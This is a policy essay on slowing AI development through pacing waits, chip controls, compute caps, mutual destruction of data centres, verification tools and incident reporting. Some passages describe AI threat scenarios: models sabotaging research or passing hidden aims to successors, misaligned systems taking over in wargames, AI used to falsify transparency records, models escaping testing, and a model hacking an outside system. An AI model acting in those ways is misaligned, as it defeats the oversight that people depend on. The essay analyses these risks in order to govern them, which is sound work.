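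The rule on older models targets the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. It also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or secretly pass its own aims to its successor. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that capabilities would build up for months without feedback from real use, and that it would be hard to tell when training had ended. The second problem is serious for companies that keep adjusting a model after its main training run, because it is unclear whether each adjustment would restart the nine months.

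Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk would be best if a government could run it well. It would reward a company for choosing a design ten times less efficient but safer, and would let development proceed when the safety evidence was strong. Mowshowitz finds it the most interesting of the four. But a company that stayed exactly at the example limit of 1% a month would run an 11% risk over a year. The assessments would also be subjective, which would make them easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

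All four depend on auditors who can see inside the companies, and another reader doubted that companies would keep admitting them voluntarily once an audit might delay training. Lifland and colleagues say the government could impose a slowdown almost at once. A third reader replied that no existing law clearly allows this and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years, but others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws in days. The government could therefore act quickly after a visible disaster but might take years to impose a slowdown meant to prevent one.

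Hammond prefers an agreement among the companies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The agreement would come with a narrow exemption from competition law and let the companies share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond would wait to address China until American companies had solved the problem among themselves.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles the rule on older models but would last 60 to 90 days instead of about nine months. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days.

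A fixed wait has little effect while each generation takes months to build, and a large one if AI reduces that to weeks or days. Suppose that every model helps build the next and that work on the next cannot begin until the wait ends:

| Time to build a generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 270-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (1.1 times as long) | 180 days (1.5 times) | 390 days (3.3 times) |
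| 30 days | 44 days (1.5 times) | 90 days (3 times) | 300 days (10 times) |
| 5 days | 19 days (3.8 times) | 65 days (13 times) | 275 days (55 times) |

These are upper limits, because a company could keep working with its previous model during the wait. They show why Amodei presents the measure as a way to stop progress from accelerating out of control rather than to slow today's research. Even a 14-day wait would limit such a chain to 26 generations a year.

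Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. In his illustration, six more generations of Claude follow the takeoff of self-improvement, so the 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks. Gould and Bostock put the total delay from a 60-day wait at only 126 days.

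For the same reason, the short wait puts little of the lead at risk. Even if China did not slow at all, twelve weeks would use up less than half of Epoch AI's seven-month average gap, and a 126-day delay would use up about four months of it. Whether the remaining lead was enough would depend on when China automated its own research, because rivals without a waiting period could go through several generations during a single wait by an American company.

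Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining suggests what a company can do with a little time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said it would extend the delay if safety and security were not good enough by January. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors were not worried about it losing its lead.

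### Chip controls and a joint slowdown

A country can slow down more safely if it also slows its rival, and American limits on chip sales to China are meant to do this. Under the square-root rule, halving China's research compute would cut its speed by about 29%. A six-month American stop would then shrink the American lead by 4.2 months instead of six. Parrack relies entirely on compute to argue that the United States could slow down without losing too much. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else, including defence.

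This advantage shrinks if China pools its compute and American companies do not. If four American companies split nine units equally, each would have 2.25 to China's one. Each could still match the speed of a single Chinese project, but would have less to spare for safety work. The advantage also depends on the controls working, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already supplied about a third of China's compute.

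Amodei's September essay combined pacing with tighter chip controls, so that democracies could slow down without losing their lead. Beijing called it a Cold War script. The two proposals are hard to separate from China's side, since a country that is behind and cannot buy the best chips may see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it behind permanently. The timing of American policy can strengthen that impression. AsiaOne reports that Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November, two days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen.

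Controls can also make a later agreement harder to verify. Smuggled chips leave no reliable sales record, so inspectors would have to find them. The restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would weaken American control over supply. Plan A's search for chips partly depends on that control. Another Chinese response is distillation. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages the technique as a way to spread AI cheaply through manufacturing, but it does not tell companies to copy American models.

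Controls might help negotiations. A government that expects to lose a race has more reason to call it off, and the United States could offer chips in return for verified compliance. Astral Codex Ten's account of Chinese strategy casts doubt on the first point. It describes leaders who do not really believe in superintelligence, are content to stay a year or two behind, and hope to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the Americans. An American lead in research would put little pressure on such leaders to make a deal.

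Protecting the lead probably makes a one-sided slowdown safer and a joint one harder to achieve. Which effect matters more depends on how likely a joint slowdown is and how much better it would be. Suppose a one-sided slowdown is worth 25 without chip controls and 32 with them, a joint one is worth 60, and the chance of a joint one without controls is 30%. Going without controls is then worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 25 = 35.5, so keeping them is better unless they push the chance of a joint slowdown below 12.5%. If a joint slowdown were worth 95, the figure Plan A gives for a well-run one, that threshold would rise to about 22%.

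Beijing's reaction to one essay is weak evidence about that chance, because governments often denounce terms they later negotiate over. The two countries were discussing a hotline for AI incidents while the controls were in force, so the controls have not ruled out all cooperation. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them, which would not reduce the United States' lead.

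The conflict is greater for a full agreement. Plan A puts the supply of new chips under joint American and Chinese control, which could not happen while the United States refused to sell China the best ones. The American government can bargain with its export controls only if it is willing to relax them, unlike Amodei, and can say in advance what China would have to do in return.

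## Limiting one input while others grow

Many slowdown measures, including chip controls, restrict only one of the inputs to AI progress. They cap compute but not research, or restrict research while chip production continues. Developers may respond by putting more effort into the unrestricted inputs, which weakens the limit while it lasts. This is called displacement. They may also build up chips or methods that they are not yet allowed to use. This stock, called an overhang, speeds up progress once the limit ends, which makes ending it more dangerous.

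### Cruisers and warheads

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. The treaty limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. It also banned the construction of most new ones for ten years. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build.

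Most navies soon treated the maximum as the standard for new cruisers. By 1930, when a treaty signed in London capped cruisers too, Japan had built or begun 12 heavy cruisers, Britain and Australia had 15 between them, and the US Congress had approved 23. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in World War II.

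The American naval officer Dudley Knox complained in 1922 that his country had thrown away its chance of naval supremacy. Later critics point out that Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and that the limits lapsed two years later. But the navies moved only part of their effort into cruisers. Japan's 12 cruisers totaled about 108,000 tons, roughly a third of its battleship allowance. Its navy had consumed nearly a third of government spending in 1921. The treaty probably left its members with smaller fleets for a decade than they would have built without it, even though it shifted some of the money into ships that its drafters had neglected.

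SALT I, the agreement reached in May 1972 at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze long-range missile launchers for five years at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun in 1970 to fit missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. It eventually put three on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, so 1,046 launchers could strike some 6,600 targets. Including those carried by bombers, American strategic warheads increased from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to 5,000.

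These missiles made a crisis more dangerous. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one of its own for every enemy missile it destroys. If each carries three, one missile might destroy three enemy missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about this beforehand.

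But the freeze did not lead to multiple warheads, because the American programme to develop them was already under way. The Soviet Union had been adding around 250 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s, and without the freeze, any it added after 1972 could have carried several warheads too. SALT I therefore failed to stop the more dangerous half of the arms race, but that does not mean it made the race worse. Later negotiators limited both launchers and warheads. According to the Quincy Institute, New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed launchers.

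### A compute cap without limits on research

AI capability similarly depends on the product of the compute used in training, C, and the efficiency of the methods, A. This product, called effective compute, is the amount of compute the same result would have taken with the original methods. A cap on training runs fixes C while A keeps growing.

If the same compute does three times as much each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it does 27 times as much after three years. A training run at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. After 15 months, a run at the limit would already match DeepSeek-R1, which used four times that much compute. To hold effective compute constant, governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the end of the third year.

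Better methods may now bring more than threefold gains a year. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. If methods had been bringing threefold gains a year and their progress also doubled in speed, they would now bring ninefold gains a year. But more compute could explain part of the change, so methods may have sped up by less.

A government that set a cap on the assumption of threefold gains could find it out of date much sooner than planned:

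| Yearly gain from better methods | What a fixed cap is worth after three years | Time until a capped run matches one 100 times as large today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times as much | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 years |
| 30 times | 27,000 times | 1.4 years |

Progress can also come in jumps that an average rate doesn't show. An architecture that worked far better on modest hardware could suddenly make a cap obsolete. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks such jumps have been rare, especially ones that work with much less compute than the frontier uses. Even a jump as large as the transformer would shorten a cap's useful life by less than two years at the threefold rate.

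Engineers who cannot train larger models under a cap have more reason to look for efficiencies, as Chinese companies with little compute have done. But they also need compute to test their ideas, so how a cap affects the pace of research may depend on what it limits. If it limits only the size of each training run, a company can spend its spare chips on thousands of smaller experiments. Limiting all the compute used for research, as the domestic compute shares would, also slows the search for better methods.

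Even with displacement, a compute cap usually slows progress. Suppose that without a cap, compute would grow fivefold a year, about the rate in the Plan A scenario for the early 2030s, and methods would improve threefold a year. Effective compute would then grow 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold if the cap held compute constant. Displacement could cancel the slowdown only if it raised the gain from methods to 15-fold a year.

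The end of the cap is more worrying. If chip production continued at the same rate, developers would have 125 times as many chips after three years, and could make their largest training run 125 times bigger almost at once. They would reach about the same level as without a cap, but skip the smaller steps at which researchers might have noticed a problem. This jump would be smaller if the cap made chips less profitable, though customers would still want chips for running existing models. Limiting chip production too could prevent the jump altogether.

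Kokotajlo describes a game that ended badly in this way in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, and about ten assumed that the United States and China had agreed in principle to something like Plan A. In one, the players restricted compute but could not see how companies were using it. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems could not do alignment research on their own, so after several years the players had learned little. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, AI developed very quickly, and misaligned systems took over.

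Something similar happened roughly twice in these games. They show how a cap can work as intended for years and still leave a country no better prepared for its removal, but they cannot show how likely this is, because the players and organisers chose the events.

Kokotajlo points out that if a hidden group with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in months with their far larger stocks. Anyone who thinks a cap is useless because clever methods can replace compute should therefore be more alarmed about what would happen without one. A short-lived cap could still be worth having in that case, although it would leave less time for anything else.

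### Holding back research while compute grows

Plan A restrains the other factor. It slows research on methods sharply and lets the number of chips grow. Forethought treats this as a pause in software from about 2030 and works out what would happen if the deal then failed. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of R, the speed-up is

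5^(log₁₀ R)

Each tenfold increase makes the explosion 5 times as fast, so a hundredfold increase makes it 25 times as fast (5 × 5) and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it about 600 times as fast (5⁴ = 625). An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Some steps take the same time however many chips are available. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay observes that if an experiment needs a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from it before the week is over. The effect can be large. Suppose that a tenth of the original year consists of such waiting:

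| Growth in compute | Year-long explosion at five times per tenfold | If a tenth of the year cannot shrink | If speed rises with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2033) | 15 days | 50 days | 37 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 14 hours | 37 days | 4 days |

The last column applies the square-root rule implied by Parrack's figures for American and Chinese research. In Kokotajlo's own illustration, an explosion in 2033 takes one month instead of a year. The figures differ widely, but under all of them governments would have much less time to react than in 2030.

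The number of potential racers would grow too. By the late 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion, and access to a public library of methods the governments had banned. Each would worry that another might secretly start one and become unbeatable within a week. Forethought argues that this fear could break the deal, because a country that expects a rival to cheat is tempted to cheat first.

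Plan A acknowledges this but still prefers growth in compute to progress in algorithms. One reason is that people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Plan A also argues that larger models of a familiar type are less likely to produce new forms of misalignment than systems built on a new principle, which could break existing safety techniques.

Extra compute also helps to offset a safety tax, the efficiency or performance lost by choosing a safer design. If a readable design needs ten times as much compute as an unreadable one, a country whose compute stock grows fivefold a year makes up the difference in about 17 months. A country with a fixed stock has to run a tenth as many systems or accept weaker ones. New data centres also support the economic growth that is supposed to keep voters and governments committed to the deal.

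### Destroying each other's compute

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the overhang. Each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, which would return both countries to roughly where they started.

Kokotajlo suggests two ways to arrange this and would use both. New American chips could require a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips a code from the United States. The two countries could also build their data centres abroad, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, and the departing staff would presumably wreck the chips. Destroying the data centres would not require missile strikes near Washington or Beijing, so it would be less likely to start a world war. The host countries could earn money and gain some influence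 over AI.

Destroying another country's data centres is meant to bring such heavy losses that no country threatens it over a tariff. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company developing a way for AI systems to learn quickly on the job, which might also undo current alignment techniques. If China's regulator approved it, the United States could protest or impose sanctions. It would destroy China's data centres only if it feared something more than losing its own.

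Forethought sees three difficulties with this arrangement, the most basic of which is detection. If inspectors need several days to notice a secret intelligence explosion, it may be over by then, or the cheater may have copied the model weights and new methods elsewhere. Kokotajlo expects total research transparency to help, because a public website would show activity in the data centres as it happened and rival companies would be watching. But a cheater would try to falsify those records, perhaps with millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses. Forethought suggests that every country build its AI systems to refuse that kind of work.

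The response also has to be fast. A country planning to cheat could disable the kill switches in advance and fly in troops to defend its sites. Banning its armed forces from the host country would make this harder. If detecting a breach and destroying the chips took three days, that would be less than 1% of a year-long intelligence explosion and a fifth of a 15-day one, but about five times the length of a 14-hour one. Growth in compute therefore makes the safeguard necessary and also leaves it less time to work.

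More participants would make a slowdown even harder to enforce. If Europe caught up, it might place some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breach, and could do little if China and Europe were cooperating.

Forethought worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Fear of retaliation, which prevents the first attack in nuclear deterrence, could prevent the punishment under Plan A. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States, because its protected reserves are only a tenth the size of America's.

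Suppose a government would lose 20 by triggering the destruction and 100 if the other side's project ended in catastrophe. It should act if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. Once AI supplies more of the economy and the loss from the destruction rises to 50, it should act only if that chance is above 50%. A country with intact chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild, so Plan A would expose those to destruction too, which could make the loss even larger. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. It notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to lift controls on its chips, even though keeping them would have been a far smaller sacrifice.

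Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down. In his example, a new president who favours AI claims that researchers have found a safe route to superintelligence, and other countries are unsure but not frightened enough to wreck their economies. Kokotajlo replies that this would still be better than the present race, because people would have had years to study the systems and criticise the safety argument. His reply is persuasive if governments judge the danger roughly correctly. If they underestimate it, they will not use the safeguard in the situation they built it for, and Kokotajlo calls such errors by regulators the greatest worry about Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan describes the stalemate in detail but provides no procedures for making decisions.

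A different danger is that someone acts too soon. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that placing data centres within a rival's reach invites sabotage, seizure and attacks based on false alarms. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some weapons would survive a first strike. The owner of a vulnerable data centre, however, might feel forced to use the chips before losing them.

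Forethought suggests that letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval might overcome hesitation, but this would make a false alarm harder to stop. It might be safer to first withhold the codes the chips need to run, if the chips could start again after the dispute. But that would be a weaker threat, and it would fail against a cheater who had already disabled the chips' off-switches.

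### How long a deal might last

The overhang is a central problem because Plan A estimates about a 50% chance that a deal would fail or seriously degrade within ten years. Friedman gives the underlying figure as roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, about 18 percentage points of it would fall in the first three years and the other 30 in the next seven, after compute had already grown a hundredfold.

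Arms control offers some evidence about whether the estimate is reasonable:

| Agreement | Years in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it later expired |
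| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |

Four of the five lasted more than ten years, but the Plan A team expects an AI deal to be more fragile than these treaties were. That seems sensible, because the deal would demand far more of its members and the advantage from breaking it would grow as AI improved. Astral Codex Ten cites the last two cases to argue that governments should use the time while they have it, instead of assuming a deal could last 50 years.

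The recent record is also worse than the earlier one. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, writes that the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms control treaties over the past 20 years. Some strategists had come to see the limits on missile defences and medium-range missiles as too restrictive. An AI deal could lose support in the same way, even if nobody cheats. Five well-known treaties are too few to establish a probability, and the estimate also counts deals that weaken but don't end.

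### Plan A without the destruction clause

Governments might accept every part of Plan A except the one that lets a rival destroy their data centres. They would struggle to defend foreign sites and rival-controlled switches to voters. The rest of the plan could work normally for years without them, so the omission would be easy to overlook.

How much it would matter depends largely on the baseline. Suppose that Plan A has a value of 95 if it holds and a 50% chance of collapse. If the parties destroy the new compute, a collapse leaves them slightly worse off than if they had never started. If they keep it, the outcome is much worse. The values below are invented:

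| | High default risk | Low default risk |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 20 | 90 |
| Collapse, new compute destroyed | 18 | 88 |
| Collapse, new compute intact | 5 | 45 |
| Plan A with destruction | 56.5 | 91.5 |
| Plan A without destruction | 50 | 70 |

Leaving out the clause can make an otherwise useful plan backfire, but only on some views of the danger. For someone who expects disaster by default, the omission makes the plan 6.5 points worse, but still much better than none. If someone thinks the default risk is only 10%, however, it turns a slight improvement into a large loss.

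The pessimist's margin could also shrink. Without the clause, each country would have more reason to fear a sudden explosion elsewhere, which might make the deal less stable. If the chance of collapse rose from 50% to 80%, the value in the first column would fall from 50 to 23, barely above the value of having no plan. A clause that nobody expects governments to use would have much the same effect as no clause.

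### Freezing hardware first

Forethought proposes reversing the order to avoid most of the overhang. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, countries would start racing with the chips they had when the deal began. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take nearly three years, and longer if they first had to build factories. The race would still start from a higher level of capability because software would have improved.

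The proposal gives up some of the safety benefits of compute, because developers short of chips would be drawn to neuralese and other efficient designs that people cannot read. Forethought replies that somebody will eventually have to learn to align such systems, and that less capable AI systems that people can still understand could help.

Software would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips. Better security would reduce the leakage, as would methods that work only at large scale or on hardware that covert projects lack, though it is uncertain how far developers could steer research towards such methods. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern than hardware progress. Someone might discover a system that learns from much less data, and presidents would have to argue over which research to allow, whereas inspectors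 can count chips.

Forethought's main argument is that freezing hardware keeps options open. Governments that freeze it can allow more later if they can't align the new designs, although construction takes time. Reversing a build-up would be much harder. If governments discovered that verification was too slow or that nobody would carry out the threatened destruction, they would have to demolish data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on.

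Kokotajlo would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, but uses reversibility as an argument for the original. A hardware freeze is easier to reverse as a policy, whereas Plan A makes the AI progress itself easier to reverse, provided that governments are willing to destroy the data centres they have built. If they are not, a data centre is nearly as permanent as an algorithm.

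On that view, freezing hardware is safer for governments that may never adopt the rest of a plan, because if the deal fails there is no new stock of chips to destroy. The case for letting compute grow is stronger when the plan to destroy the chips is credible and covert projects are the greater worry. Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first but is unsure which approach is safer, and suspects the AI Futures Project is unsure too.

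## Measures that need no agreement

A freeze on new data centres would need the consent of rival governments, but a company or government can adopt some other measures by itself. The most useful of these are robust, meaning they improve the expected outcome whether or not the rest of the plan is implemented.

### Testing whether a measure is robust

In the earlier notation, A is robust if V(A) > V(neither) and V(both) > V(B). With seven components in a full plan, a thorough check of any one of them would mean comparing outcomes with and without it for all 64 combinations of the other six. Three questions make a workable substitute:

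- Does the measure help if nobody adopts anything else?
- Does it help rivals catch up, or weaken anyone's restraint?
- Can people undo it if it goes wrong?

A measure that achieves nothing by itself can still be worth taking, even though it is not strictly robust. Suppose that research into monitoring devices would raise the value of an international agreement from 50 to 60, and that there is a 10% chance of an agreement. The research then adds one point on average, so it is worth doing if its costs and side effects total less than one point.

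*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank IFP, applies a similar test to its 23 "low-regret" recommendations. Each must have minor downsides or clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small. It must also not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. This test is for finding measures that would still be worthwhile if we were wrong about how dangerous AI is, whereas the three questions are for finding those that would be worthwhile without the rest of a plan.

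The two tests can give different results. IFP recommends tighter controls on chip exports. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's 2025 guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, lists those controls among the policies that might do harm, because they encourage smuggling and Chinese chipmaking and so make a later agreement harder to verify.

The answers below are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

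| Measure | Does it help alone? | Most serious way to backfire | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Yes | It hides a secret project | Yes |
| Registers of chips and sites | Somewhat | It guides coercion or attack | Only in part, because copies survive |
| Verification research | Very little | It creates false confidence | The spending can stop, but the knowledge remains |
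| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Companies tell fewer employees | Yes, except for what has leaked |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Companies stop looking for incidents | Yes |
| Government testing | Yes | Officials use the results arbitrarily | Yes, though slowly |
| Ability to halt training | Yes, if someone uses it | Developers take bigger risks | Yes |

### Protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. Companies protect the weights by limiting which people and machines can read them and by watching for intruders. They can also cap the speed at which data leaves a data centre. At 100 kilobytes a second, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take nearly four months to copy.

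According to IFP, AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. IFP wants the government to build a secure cluster as a model for others, and cites estimates by the research organisation RAND of $37–50 million for a small trial facility and $277–345 million for a larger one. A secure cluster would help even without an agreement, because theft could otherwise erase the American lead overnight. It could also make it harder for a dangerous model to escape during testing.

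Marsh nevertheless lists highly secure data centres among the uncertain policies. Poor security works a little like transparency, since it makes an intelligence explosion harder to hide. A company that expects thieves to take its next model also has less reason to rush it. Good security removes both restraints.

Theft is a bad substitute for transparency, however. A foreign government that steals a model learns what it can do but has no reason to tell anyone else, and it now has the model as well. A company can protect its weights and still report what its models can do, or let embedded evaluators study them on its own premises. Security is most likely to backfire when a company does neither. Strong security is also easier to reverse than weak security, because a company can relax it later but nobody can recover stolen weights.

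### Registers of chips and computing sites

A chip register lists AI chips above a certain power, with their owners and locations. Marsh thinks the United States could start one without foreign help. Intelligence agencies would look for large data centres abroad, and officials would gather details of domestic ones, probably under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. IFP proposes that the Commerce Department build a register from chipmakers' sales records. It also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chips to confirm their location.

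A register of AI chips could expose smuggling even if no slowdown follows. It is more useful if it starts early, because every year of delay adds chips that inspectors would later have to trace, and China is making more of its own chips. But a register cannot show what the chips are used for, so it would not reveal a forbidden training run by itself.

The main danger of a chip register is coercion. A government that knows where a rival's chips are can threaten to destroy them, and Marsh warns that preparing to sabotage foreign data centres could provoke a preventive attack. At home, officials could use the register to pressure companies or take over their compute. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A's monitoring equipment would make it technically easy for governments to read most of what people ask AI systems. With a register, governments would know where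 to install that equipment, though the register alone would not give them access to what people ask.

Satellites can find large sites, so much of the information about them is already available. The register adds the most information about small sites and individual owners, but it also intrudes on them the most. A high size threshold and a ban on recording customers' work would reduce the risk of abuse, but would also make the register less useful against a covert project that spreads its chips across many small sites.

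### Tools for a slowdown

Verification research aims to let a company or country prove a claim about its computing without revealing its secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of such claims: a data centre is only running finished models, the model in use is one that passed certain tests, or a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo is building a trial system that checks computations by repeating them. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its devices and publish the results, including the failures.

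IFP reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying AI agreements. It proposes a contest in which each team gets a small computing cluster, signs mock agreements with the other teams, and wins prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated. Marsh wants engineers to design a kit that would restrict existing data centres to running approved models. Without one, a government might have to unplug the chips to be sure nobody was training models on them, and companies would lobby hard against losing their main source of revenue. Fitting the kits quickly would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

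These verification tools are of little use until someone makes a promise worth checking. Companies might use them without a treaty, for instance to prove to one another that they do not train on dangerous virology data. The worst outcome would be a device that seemed reliable but was not, because governments might then adopt a limit that only honest parties kept. Contests that reward people for finding ways to fool the device make this less likely. Politicians could also use unfinished tools as a reason to delay limits, even though human inspectors could start sooner.

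The best-known request for such tools came from the AI industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. By early August it had more than 1,300 signers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment among them.

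The signers wanted the US government to back international work on technology and rules that could slow automated AI development if this became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Gold nevertheless wrote for CNN that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, not a pause now. OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

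Because the letter asked for tools, people on both sides of the slowdown debate could sign it without giving anything up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the appeal: executives increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but no company could risk slowing down alone.

The request was also vague. IFP points out that the letter doesn't specifically justify its claims and could cover many different policies. Engineers need more detail. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. A government could answer the letter by funding general research, but that research would be more useful if officials first drafted the limits they might want to check.

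The letter could have backfired if companies had used it as an excuse to do nothing until the tools arrived. OpenAI did not wait, since it revealed three weeks after the letter that it had paused some of its training. Its stated reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of its next model, so the letter probably contributed little to the decision.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

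Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing employees who report a danger. California's SB 53 covers employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to reports of security weaknesses and threats to public safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends similar protection inside a government-run project, along with formal ways to dissent and emergency channels to its leaders.

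Whistleblowers can reveal things that an inspector would not think to ask about, as defectors did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Protecting them also makes every later limit easier to enforce, because a company that wants to cheat has to trust everyone involved. Protection works less well before there are limits, since an employee may see something reckless that is neither illegal nor clearly catastrophic.

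A company might respond by telling fewer people what it is doing. That would leave fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake, but this secrecy would also slow the company's own research. Employees could also reveal methods that help rivals. Confidential channels to officials, which *Radical Optionality* recommends building early, reduce that risk but depend on officials acting on what they hear.

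Incident reporting does not depend on an employee coming forward. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and say whether it involved internal use of a model. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover models that a company uses only internally. IFP concludes that neither California's nor New York's existing law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

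Hugging Face had detected and contained that attack, and told the police, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. A report due within 72 hours of OpenAI making that connection would therefore have given officials little new information. Reporting is most useful when there is no outside victim to raise the alarm. It also lets companies learn from one another's failures. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. Other developers that use outside testers could check for the same mistake without learning anything about how to build a better model.

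A duty to report, like a duty to publish, could make companies look less hard for problems unless the law also requires them to monitor their most capable models. IFP also worries that a frightening incident could lead to hasty rules, such as a blanket ban on new data centres. This is a reason to gather information before a crisis, while officials still have time to interpret it.

### Government testing

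The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American agency for testing frontier models. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and would let the agency place people inside AI companies. IFP has previously proposed a staff of 184 for it. An executive order already directs security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

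Government testing of AI models helps even if no new law follows, because officials can warn hospitals, banks and power companies about a new kind of attack. With its own test results, a government considering a limit also does not have to rely on the companies' account of what their models can do. However, tests before release do not cover risks during the months when only the developer uses a model.

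Marsh admits that more expertise in government could make bad regulation more likely, or help the executive branch take control of the industry, but considers this a minor drawback. Events in 2026 make the risk look more serious. Nolan writes that by late July, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

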